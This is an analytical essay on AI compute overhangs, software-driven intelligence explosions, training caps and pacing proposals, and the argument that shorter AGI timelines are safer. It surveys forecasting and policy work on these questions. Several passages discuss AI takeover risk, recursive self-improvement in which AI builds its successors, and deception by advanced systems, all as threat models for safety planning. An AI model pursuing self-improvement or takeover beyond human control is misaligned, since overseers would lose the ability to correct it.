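Training time is another possible bottleneck, since a lab that needs three months to train each new model can't produce a new generation every week. But developers can use part of every efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, developers can cut training time to a third and still train with ten times as much effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden required training runs to become twice as fast each time the pace of progress doubled, their headline probabilities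 changed by no more than two percentage points. Training time would delay an explosion more than prevent one, provided that a model can learn as much from a short run as from a long one.

### What 2026 adds

Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models of 2026 gives some support to people who expect large gains from software alone. The figure is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, so most of those models' improvement over GPT-4 must have come from something other than larger training runs. However, Anthropic was spending billions of dollars on compute for research while it developed them, so their improvement doesn't show how much progress is possible on fixed hardware.

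If the first AGI took 10²⁶ operations to train instead of the 10²⁸ that Davidson and Houlden assumed, it would be only 100 times less efficient than human learning. Their estimate of how much software efficiency could still improve would then shrink by two orders of magnitude.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a mathematical condition for AI research to become self-amplifying. He adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology. A small improvement in AI makes later research more productive, but only part of this gain survives review, testing and the training of the next model, and further progress becomes harder. His version of the number is the surviving gain divided by the increase in difficulty. If it is above one, an improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below one, the effect dies away. In Davidson and Houlden's formula,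 the gain is λα and the increase in difficulty is β, so his number is essentially their r.

His version shows that people can lower the number without slowing the AI systems themselves. If an improvement would raise research productivity by 3 per cent and make further progress 2 per cent harder, the number is 1.5. If slow human review or failed tests halve the productivity gain, the number falls to 0.75 and there is no explosion.

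He also finds that extra compute or spending can speed up AI progress without changing the number. A lab may therefore improve very quickly while its number is below one, or its number may go above one without progress visibly speeding up at first. The rapid progress of 2026 would look much the same in either case, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting it. Several labs that learn from each other can also go above one together, even if none of them would alone.

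The length of each cycle also matters, because an improvement can't help with the next one until a new model contains it, however much research a lab does. If the number is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, an extra bit of progress takes at least about ten months to double. With one-month cycles, it could double in less than two months. Burtsev also shows that the explosion can end by itself if the remaining discoveries become hard enough to bring the number back below one. His results are theoretical, and he does not estimate the current number.

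### Whether an earlier AGI leaves less to improve

Under this definition, the commenter in *Taboo “compute overhang”* thought it was "quite straightforward that shorter timelines imply a smaller compute overhang", and suggested that this might be what Altman had meant. The commenter didn't explain why, but the natural argument is that if AGI arrives earlier, there are fewer chips for better software to run on.

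*Superintelligence 27*, which summarizes another of Bostrom's chapters, gives a second reason. With more hardware, people need less understanding to build machine intelligence and are more likely to rely on brute force. An AGI that arrives later, when chips are abundant, may therefore be more wasteful and have more room to improve.

Davidson and Houlden's comparison with the brain makes this easy to check. If human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, the first AGI's training compute divided by 10²⁴ shows how much efficiency it has to gain before it matches a human. A smaller training run means a smaller gap. But short timelines don't always mean a smaller run, as these invented numbers illustrate:

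| Why AGI arrives when it does | Training run (operations) | Gap to human learning |
|---|---|---|
| Later AGI, for comparison | 10²⁸ | 10,000-fold |
| Sooner, because researchers find better algorithms | 10²⁷ | 1,000-fold |
| Sooner, because developers spend more on training | 10²⁹ | 100,000-fold |
| Sooner, because AGI is easier than people expected | 10²⁷ | 1,000-fold |

The commenter is right if better algorithms bring AGI forward, because researchers will then have already made some of the improvements that AI would otherwise have made after AGI. If developers instead reach AGI sooner by spending more, they use more chips to make up for cruder algorithms. Better algorithms could then do much more with those chips, so the overhang grows.

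*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a LessWrong post, reaches the same conclusion about spending. In its model, capability is the sum of the orders of magnitude gained from investment, more efficient hardware and more efficient software, and takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level. If one of the three contributes more before takeoff, the others contribute less, so they have more potential left when takeoff starts. When investment uses up its potential three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. When the model also includes the extra copies that a larger training cluster can run, the same change raises the maximum speed from 24 to 52.

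Many of the post's parameters are arbitrary, so only the direction of the change is informative. Davidson's earlier takeoff model gave the same direction when the post's author tried faster spending in it. But a commenter pointed out that the room to spend more, which the post treats as fixed, grows as factories make more AI chips, so spending early also gives it less time to grow. The post adds that early spending makes no difference to takeoff if developers would have reached their maximum budget before AGI anyway.

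The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. If AGI turns out to be easier than people expected, the training run would be smaller, which suggests a smaller gap. But Forethought argues that shorter timelines make a software explosion more likely, because researchers will have had less time to use up the easy improvements and r is less likely to have fallen below one. In their last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden estimated r at 1.7 for the software of the time and 1.2 for the software of 2030, which shows how large this effect might be.

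The table can't settle this, because software could keep improving after it matches human learning, before it reaches the limits. Having one order of magnitude less to gain before that point makes little difference when the possible gains beyond it could be anywhere from four to ten orders of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden's formula allows a rough comparison of how fast software would improve just after AGI. With their median values, the growth rate of software is proportional to research inputs to the power 0.6, divided by the level of software to the power 0.25. Suppose AGI arrives a year later, when the developer has three times as many chips, and each chip can run the same number of AI researchers in both cases. The extra inputs make progress 1.9 times as fast. But if software has doubled every three months, as they assume it recently has, it is also 16 times better by then, which halves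 the speed of progress. The two effects almost cancel, and a small change in either exponent could change which is larger. So when AGI is merely easier than people expected, an early arrival doesn't clearly make this overhang smaller or larger.

The effect here is clearer when developers deliberately bring AGI forward. Doing so with larger training runs enlarges this overhang and shrinks the scale-up overhang, while better algorithms do the reverse.

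## Compute that builds up during a pause

Compute can also build up if governments limit the size of training runs while chip factories carry on as before. This widens the gap between the largest run developers could do and the largest they are allowed to do. That gap is the pause overhang, and it determines how much training runs could jump in size once the limit no longer holds.

Let L be the largest run the limit permits, A₀ the value of A when the limit starts, and g the factor by which A grows each year. After w years the overhang is

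(A₀ ÷ L) × g^w

The first factor is how much developers could already have scaled up when the pause began, and the second is how much A grows during the pause. Suppose governments had capped training runs at 10²⁷ operations in late 2026, when A was very roughly 1.8×10²⁸. The first factor would be about 18. If A kept tripling every year, the second factor would reach 27 after three years, and the overhang would be about 490. If A grew only 1.5-fold a year, the overhang would be about 60.

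These figures are upper limits on the jump, because labs weren't using all their chips for single runs before the cap and might not start afterwards. Without a cap, the largest run would have grown only about fivefold in those three years at the pace since mid-2025, but 125-fold at the average pace since 2020.

### When a cap leads to a rebound

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a cap on training compute would lead to rapid progress later only if two things happen. The cap must end suddenly or somebody must evade it, and developers must then be able to catch up to roughly where they would have been without it. Accumulated chips don't lead to rapid progress while the cap stays in place and nobody can evade it.

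A cap could end suddenly in several ways. It might expire on a fixed date, or a court might strike it down. A government might repeal it because a rival country had made a shocking advance, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik. The risk of evasion depends partly on the threshold, since inspectors can find runs above 10²⁶ operations much more easily than runs above 10²⁰. Runs above any given threshold also tend to get harder to find as the world's stock of chips grows.

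For the second condition, Stein-Perlman compared two simple models. In one, developers return to an underlying curve of progress as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. The table shows the largest training run under each model, as a multiple of the capped run. It assumes a two-year cap, fivefold annual growth without a cap, and a six-month catch-up.

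| Years since the cap began | No cap | Cap, then catch-up | Cap, then the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (cap ends) | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 56 | 56 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 125 | 125 | 5 |
| 4 | 625 | 625 | 25 |

Catching up means fitting two and a half years of growth into six months. What happens to a leading company that pauses alone also depends on the choice of model. The company keeps most of its lead if it can catch up; otherwise, the pause uses up the lead.

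Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models but didn't know where. He asked, as one test, how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. Published estimates allow a rough answer. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, methods in 2018 were about an eighth as efficient as those behind GPT-3 in 2020. A GPT-4-sized run of 2×10²⁵ operations in 2018 would then have been equivalent to a 2020 run with about eight times GPT-3's compute. That is a big advance on GPT-3 but well short of GPT-4, so the extra chips would have closed part of the gap between them, and closing the rest would have required better algorithms.

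Experience with smaller runs also matters, because a run of 10²⁸ operations will go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Even if a lab tripled its training compute every four months, the fast pace assumed earlier, it would need almost two years to use up a 490-fold overhang.

Feedback loops make full catch-up even less likely. Better AI normally brings in revenue, attracts investors and researchers, speeds up research and generates useful data from customers. A pause interrupts this, so developers end it with less money, talent, research and data than they would otherwise have had. Another loop could slow progress, since frightening capabilities might provoke public opposition, but Stein-Perlman judged that the loops speed up progress on balance.

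A pause that only stops labs from training larger models leaves them more able to catch up afterwards than a ban on AI products would. They can go on selling the models they have, so they keep the revenue, the customer data and probably most of their staff.

Even a full rebound wouldn't necessarily make pausing worse than not pausing. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post, illustrates this with a scale on which AI becomes dangerous at 10 points. The case against pausing assumes that AI would cover all 10 points in a single leap after the pause. It also assumes that, without a pause, researchers would have learned something at the harmless levels that still applied at the dangerous one. The post grants the second assumption for the sake of argument and replies that a pause would still gain time in many cases.

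### The search for a precedent

If technologies usually returned quickly to their old trend after a pause, history should contain examples. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, also from 2023, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs from two collections, one of 135 technologies and the other of 21 detailed case studies. He looked for a clear upward trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the trend, driven by inputs that had improved during the pause. He concluded that there were no good examples.

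The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very fast progress followed. But the record never quite returned to its old trend before stalling again. Few people had much reason to spend money on it. With more at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, which would have made the jump smaller.

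The graph of progress in optical cables has exactly the shape that the overhang argument predicts, but the pause had a technical cause. The fourth generation of the technology needed three changes to work at once, whereas most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as physicists exhausted one design and invented the next. Both cases are closer to the waiting overhang, because nobody had forbidden the work.

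The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more productive and other countries went on brewing. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. He also considered nuclear power, where supporters hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs to a tenth, back to the level of the 1960s. Nobody predicts that costs would fall about a millionfold, to where the trend of the mid-1960s would have taken them by now.

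A LessWrong discussion of the article considered the US Navy between the world wars as a partial case. But the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern, and a rising trend mostly meant that a country was spending a larger share of its income on ships.

Heninger found that rebounds are uncommon among technologies in general, but most technologies don't have a crucial input that improves as fast as AI chips do. One reader made this objection at AI Impacts, arguing that the bottleneck is often research on the technology itself, whereas AI's bottleneck may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. The land speed record slightly supports the objection, because it is the only case with both a pause with an outside cause and a much better input at the end of it, and it did rebound. Heninger thought an overhang after a pause was plausible and worth worrying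 about, but he expected AI to resume at a similar or slower rate.

### What the limit covers

"Pause" can refer to very different restrictions, and they leave different things free to accumulate.

| Limit on | What keeps growing | What could rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Single training runs | Chips and algorithms | The size of the largest run |
| All research compute | Chips, mainly for customers, and algorithms more slowly | Both experiments and large runs |
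| Chip production | Algorithms | Little, until factories expand |
| Algorithmic research | Chips | The speed of software progress |

Stein-Perlman called the claim that slowing AI creates an overhang far too strong, because some methods of slowing it plainly don't. If governments make chips scarcer or more expensive, fewer chips accumulate. The main example of a method that does create an overhang is a cap on single training runs. Such a cap has a second weakness, because researchers can keep improving algorithms with experiments below it.

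*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute such improvements take. It lists 36 innovations that developers used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments in the original research paper. He also recorded how fast the hardware was, because some innovations need many chips for only a short time. Nine of the 36 took negligible operations, but one of these, a technique for large-scale training called ZeRO, still needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

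He then asked which innovations researchers could still have made under various compute caps. A cap at the compute that trained GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of them. Even these severe caps would have allowed the experiments behind the Transformer, the most valuable innovation in Gundlach and colleagues' study, because it took about 4×10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight older chips.

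Researchers under a cap might not have recognised the Transformer's value, however, since most of its advantage appears only at scale. Barnett's totals also omit failed experiments, later tests on large models and everything that companies kept secret. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median requirements in 2028 will be about 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. Caps near those levels might slow algorithmic progress, but a cap of 10²⁷ operations on a single run would barely affect it.

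Under such a cap, AI would keep improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a capped run after three years would achieve as much as a run with 27 times the compute at the start. This steady improvement would make the eventual rebound less of a shock, because people would already be used to better models, but it would also make a fixed cap less protective each year.

The same is true of chips that the authorities never find. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that compute outside the restrictions can do more as algorithms improve. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do it in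 about four and a half. The estimate he relied on ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the developer with a tenth of the compute could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, that developer would take about 15 months.

Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on it and they would have less compute. He also suggests that the authorities could tighten compute limits over time to offset better algorithms. He thinks a large coalition of countries that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but probably not for decades. Restricting algorithmic research directly would be much harder, because a country cannot easily check what a rival's researchers are working on, and the surveillance needed to find every secret project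 would be frightening in itself.

A plan that restricted algorithms while letting hardware grow would produce the largest overhang. In July 2026, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examined such a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would halt software progress around 2030, just before an intelligence explosion, but keep building data centres. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

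Davidson and Houlden's median values give a similar result. By their formula, ten times the compute makes software progress four times as fast. The year would shrink to about three weeks in 2033 and to a day and a half in 2040. Both calculations assume that extra chips keep speeding up research over four orders of magnitude, which is a large extrapolation.

Forethought adds that software would accumulate too. Under the plan, companies could invent new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once.

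AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement dissolved, and refers to the group's remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them in response to cheating. Forethought doubts that a country would carry out the attack. Detecting the cheating might take days, by which time the takeoff could be over, and if one country did retaliate, both would lose their data centres and probably most of their AI-built industry.

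Forethought leans towards the alternative of stopping chip production and letting software improve slowly. This has drawbacks too, because software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that do not. But a government that limits chips at first can allow more later, while one that starts by building them will find it very hard to get rid of them.

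### Proposals to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. Most proposals that followed aim to slow progress rather than stop it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting AI development and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, and sees pacing as a way to choose how fast development goes. He divides the proposals into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and direct limits on the speed of progress.

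*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the most detailed input limit. AI companies would log what every chip is doing and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. The companies would then move compute from capabilities research, which includes experiments and training stronger models, to serving customers and safety research. In an example disclosure, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

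The AI Futures Project's earlier proposals go further. One would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for capabilities. Requiring them to use 100 per cent for customers would amount to a pause. Another proposal would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

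*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also recommends a hard cap on total research compute over a six-month pause in training runs. The difference matters because the labs have such large fleets of chips. In 100 days, 15 per cent of OpenAI's fleet could perform about 2.7×10²⁷ operations, nearly three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A lab under Larsen and Dean's cap could therefore still break the record for the largest training run if it gave up its other capabilities research for three months. The cap works mainly by taking away experiments and the chips that AI researchers run on.

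In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) uses "overhang" for gaps that advancing models create, and suggests that pacing would help the leading labs by giving them time to reduce those gaps. This is compatible with the claim that a cap on training creates a different gap.

### Moving the chips back

Reallocation leaves the chips in place, so a company could in principle reverse it. In Larsen and Dean's example, raising the share of compute used for capabilities from 15 per cent back to 64 would increase that compute 4.3-fold. By a rough estimate from Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be about 1.9 times as fast if people do the research. It would be up to 4.3 times as fast if AI systems do the research and run on the same chips, because labour would rise along with compute. Raising the share from 5 per cent back to 64 would make progress between 3 and 13 times as fast.

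Because the cap is a percentage, it also allows more compute as a company buys chips. If the fleet triples in a year, 15 per cent of the new fleet is 45 per cent of the old one, so the company can follow the rule and still have 70 per cent of the compute it used for capabilities before the cap. This reduces both the slowdown and the shock when the rule ends.

Much of the switch could probably happen within days or weeks, since the same chips can serve customers and run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, labs may be able to keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for one or two years, even if they get new chips more slowly, by giving training a larger share of their chips. A single enormous training run would take longer to arrange, because it works best at one site.

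The harder obstacles are commercial and legal. A company that took half its chips away from customers would lose the revenue that pays for the next data centre, and some of those customers would go to a competitor. It would hardly do this just because a rule had expired, but it might well if it was racing a rival that had broken the rule, or if it believed AGI was within reach. Auditors who can see what every chip is doing would at least notice the change. For international agreements, the AI Futures Project wants governments to develop ways of modifying data centres so that they can run models but not train them. That should make switching back to training much slower, although the company could still run AI systems that do research, which doesn't require training.

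Some supporters of pacing assume that a country that slowed down could quickly speed up again. AI Futures Project argues that the United States has room to slow down because China would need about a year to catch up, and the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That advantage is most reassuring if the chips can return to research quickly, so the ability to speed up again is part of what makes pacing an acceptable risk for the country that does it.

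Governments could reduce the danger by ending a limit gradually. If the ceiling on training runs doubled each year while A tripled, three years would add a factor of 3.4 to the overhang instead of 27. If the ceiling rose as fast as A, the limit would add nothing. A speed limit on capabilities would directly restrain a rebound while the limit was in force. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei included one among his principles for legislation. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

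### A rebound or a slump

People have two opposite worries about what follows a pause. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI progress might not be linear* describes the first in a discussion of technical plateaus. While AI progress is stalled, chips get cheaper and the supply of energy and skilled people grows, so progress can be explosive once investment returns. The article's hypothetical example is a world in which developers first built today's language models when compute was a hundred times cheaper.

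The other worry is that AI development would be hard to restart. Heninger thought a ban would destroy the excitement that a new technology depends on. Investors would quickly move their money elsewhere. Researchers would leave more slowly but be harder to win back, and students would choose other careers. Chip companies would lose one of their main customers, so hardware would improve more slowly than without the ban.

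He also doubted that all restrictions would end with the ban, because the coalition that passed it would still exist and the industry opposing it would have less money and influence. Governments and scientific bodies often keep restricting an activity after they lift a ban on it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and a conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Scientists have since relaxed some of them, but the rules remain stricter than before the halt.

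Heninger's argument about money is weaker against the proposals of 2026 than against the total ban he imagined. Larsen and Dean propose that companies serve more customers, and because demand already exceeds supply, companies could keep buying chips with the revenue. Some of that demand presumably depends on the expectation of better models, so it might weaken in a long slowdown, but there is no obvious reason for it to collapse in the first year.

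Both worries are therefore unlikely to apply fully to the same policy. If a pause ends the investment boom, g falls towards 1 and few extra chips accumulate. If the boom continues because customers keep paying, chips accumulate and developers still have the money and staff for a restart. The pacing proposals resemble the second case, so they carry more risk of a rebound and less risk of a slump. But a slump wouldn't remove the chips that companies already own. In the example of a cap at 10²⁷ operations, developers could do a run 18 times larger on the day the cap ended even if chip purchases had stopped completely, as long as the chips still worked.

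## Are shorter timelines safer? The argument premise by premise

Altman compressed his case for an early AGI into one sentence of a footnote. Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, wrote out the longer argument they thought he had in mind. They had no contact with OpenAI's leadership, filled in many gaps themselves and did not fully believe the conclusion, though they found the case stronger than they had expected. It has four main premises:

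1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast or discontinuous one.
2. A compute overhang makes takeoff faster or less continuous.
3. The overhang will be smaller if AGI comes sooner.
4. Time during takeoff is worth more than the time people give up before it.

Hadshar and Lintz accept that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be better than an early one with a slow takeoff, because people would have just as much time during takeoff and more before it. But they argue that people who wait may not get a slow takeoff. If a slow takeoff were equally likely later, there would be no reason to hurry.

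### What a slow takeoff would achieve

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that a slow takeoff would be safer. It would give governments and companies time to respond to new dangers, and to coordinate once the dangers are obvious. A continuous takeoff, in which capabilities grow in small steps, would help even if it were quick, because researchers hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next (get it to pursue the goals people intend). GPT-5 might help to align GPT-6, but it would probably be little use with a system ten generations ahead.

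One drawback of a slow takeoff, Hadshar and Lintz write, is that more companies and countries can build powerful AI during it. They thought short timelines would partly solve this, because the leading developers would probably still be a handful of Western companies.

An overhang could also plausibly speed up takeoff, since spare hardware makes it easier to improve AI quickly. But removing the spare hardware may not make takeoff slow. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025), from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, responds to people who want the smartest AIs to use nearly all the world's computing power as soon as possible. These people argue that no single breakthrough could then suddenly release thousands of powerful AIs, because no chips would be left to run them.

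Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next, but too quick in evolutionary terms for other animals to adapt. An AI that filled much of the world's hardware might likewise be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster AIs could soon follow. They point out that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about 100 watts, as much as a large light bulb. The 1.1-gigawatt site at New Carlisle uses as much power as 11 million human bodies, so efficiency could improve a great deal.

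They add that the hardware used for training can run copies afterwards. A world with no idle chips can therefore still have a post-AGI overhang and a copies overhang. The point about thresholds is harder to assess. AI has passed human level in one skill after another over many years, which is some evidence against a single threshold for general intelligence. There could still be a threshold for AI research, because a system that can do 95 per cent of the work might have to wait for people to do the rest, while a system that can do all of it would not.

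### Whether an early AGI leaves a smaller overhang

The answer to this depends on the kind of overhang, and often on why AGI comes early.

| Overhang | Smaller if AGI comes sooner? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Usually not | Training runs still have room to grow, unless developers reached AGI sooner by doing larger runs |
| Waiting | Yes | Chips have less time to accumulate before somebody finds the missing insight |
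| Copies | Yes, but it remains large | Even the chips from a fairly small training run could run a great many copies |
| Post-AGI | Undecided | Finding better algorithms beforehand shrinks it, while spending more on training enlarges it |
| Pause | Depends on the cause of the delay | Chips accumulate under a cap on training runs, but not if governments make chips scarce |

Hadshar and Lintz claimed only that the overhang was plausibly lower in 2023 than it would be later. They listed three things that could suddenly increase the supply of compute or the gap between what labs have and what they use: an advance in computing technology, a jump in the money available for chips, and a moratorium on large training runs. They added in a footnote that the overhang might not grow if labs competed harder, presumably because labs in a race would use their chips as soon as they got them.

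Competition did intensify, and the labs have kept their chips busy, but mostly with experiments and customers, so the room to scale up remains.

Altman's other reason for preferring short timelines was coordination, which is a separate argument from overhang. In 2023 there were only a few leading labs, all in the West, and most said they took the risks seriously. Developing AI also took so much compute that everyone could see who was doing it. More labs might catch up or split off later, and Western labs would probably find it harder to cooperate with Chinese labs than with each other.

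A commenter objected that the post treats hardware progress as fixed. Advanced chips depend on a long, fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few participants could slow everyone down, and coordinating chip factories might be much easier than coordinating software developers. The omission is serious because slower chip production would lengthen timelines and shrink most of these overhangs. Anyone concerned mainly about overhang should probably prefer slower production to an early AGI.

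Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) expects takeoff to be slower, not faster, if timelines are longer. The note is mainly about when people should spend money and effort on AI safety, and it compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff in the later worlds. First, AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or producing more chips. Software is the fastest of these feedback loops and people will probably automate it first, so an early intelligence explosion is likely to run on software and a late one on chip production. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards.

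These are reasons to expect early AGI and fast takeoff to occur together, but they don't show that hurrying causes a fast takeoff. Suppose AI is either easy to improve, in which case AGI arrives in 2030 and takeoff lasts six months, or hard to improve, in which case AGI arrives in 2045 and takeoff lasts five years. Suppose also that hurrying would bring AGI forward by a year and lengthen takeoff by a month in either case. Altman would then be right that hurrying slows takeoff. Forethought would also be right that late AGI probably means a slower takeoff, because both happen when AI is hard to improve, which a lab can't change by waiting.

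Forethought's note still undermines the broader case for aiming for early AGI with a slow takeoff, because that combination may be rather unlikely. The note estimates that, if AI does not take over, the future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mostly because a small group would be less likely to seize extreme power. AI takeover would also be less likely, since society would have had more years to prepare. But the note also estimates that 2035 would be 55 to 90 per cent better than 2045, mainly because authoritarian countries, especially China, would probably have more influence by then. The note describes itself as rough, and a different view of geopolitics could easily reverse the comparison between 2035 and 2045.

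One of the note's arguments for an early AGI is that current models start with a good understanding of what people value, because developers train them on human writing. A later method might instead train AI from scratch to win strategy games, and such a system would probably be harder to align.

### Trading a year now for time later

Even if hurrying makes takeoff longer, people will usually have less time in total. The argument therefore works only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz give three reasons to think so. Safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems once those systems exist, governments tend to regulate things they have already seen, and the public learns to cope with AI by living with weaker versions of it.

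In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, Paul Christiano thought that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring AGI forward by only half a year. Investment, chip production, the training of new researchers and the building of products also drive progress, and they can't all speed up by a full year. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later. If a year later on is twice as valuable as a year now, the gain equals the loss, and hurrying makes no net difference.

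More generally, suppose hurrying removes one year now but adds s later years, each worth v of today's years. The net gain is then s × v − 1 of today's years.

| Years returned | Later years worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth 5 times | Worth 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +4 |

Some people would choose the right-hand column. Christiano thought work done closer to a catastrophe was at least ten times as valuable as most of the safety community's work. A commenter under Hadshar and Lintz's post also suggested a factor of ten for alignment research, because the field had seemed stuck before GPT-3.5. With that factor, hurrying would be worthwhile if it added more than about five weeks later for each year lost now.

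Christiano nevertheless thought that faster progress had been good for safety until about GPT-3 but had probably become harmful by 2023. If developers had built GPT-3 in 2010, he guessed, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018. Progress from there would have been slower, because the easy improvements would have been gone and training runs would already have been large, so the world would have had longer to prepare. He admitted that he might later decide the turning point came after 2023, if serious safety work turned out to begin only once researchers had dangerous behaviour to study.

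His turning point makes sense if the value of time rises as AGI approaches. In 2010 the year people gave up was worth very little, so v was large. A year was worth much more by 2023, and more still by late 2026. As v falls towards one, hurrying becomes a net loss unless it gives back nearly the whole year. So the argument that favoured hurrying in 2010 can count against it now, even if views about overhangs haven't changed.

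The other number, s, is no easier to estimate. A second commenter under Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three later, which is the reverse of Christiano's exchange. But preliminary work described by a researcher at AI Impacts suggests a lower figure. He and his colleagues looked at AI and other technologies, and large advances did not seem to be followed by slower progress. If that holds for AI, s is close to zero and hurrying now gains almost no time later. He stressed that the data were limited and the statistics not rigorous, and his best guess was still that faster progress now means slower progress later.

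It also matters when the returned time comes. Christiano valued later time, near the most dangerous systems, and much of it could fall before AGI, when people still do most of the research. Altman, in his footnote, counts takeoff as starting at AGI. If the returned months come after that, AI may be doing much of the safety work, and the value of those months depends on whether people can check that work. Hadshar and Lintz report the hopeful view that evaluating alignment research is much easier than doing it. One of their readers doubted that this would stay true once AI became smarter than the people evaluating it.

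Soares thinks time before takeoff is worth more than this argument allows. In his published comments on a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* that Altman had sent him, he wrote that if progress in AI capabilities stopped immediately, researchers would have many years of alignment work to do on existing models, such as working out what happens inside them. He did not expect releasing weak systems to smooth out the sharp changes he foresaw, and he suspected that the argument for doing so was partly a rationalization for continuing to do exciting work.

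In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares argued that some alignment research has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't make up for lost years. Suppose one essential part takes 25 years however many people work on it. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers finish with a year to spare, but if somebody brings AGI forward by two years, they will be a year short. Well-funded work during takeoff would not make up that year unless AI could do the remaining research much faster than people.

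Christiano answers this kind of objection by arguing that researchers learn most from systems close to posing a risk, because those systems can show deception and other dangerous behaviour. That is a good reason to value the later years highly, but researchers may still have useful work to do on earlier models. Soares's point about sequence would also still apply to any theory that takes decades to develop.

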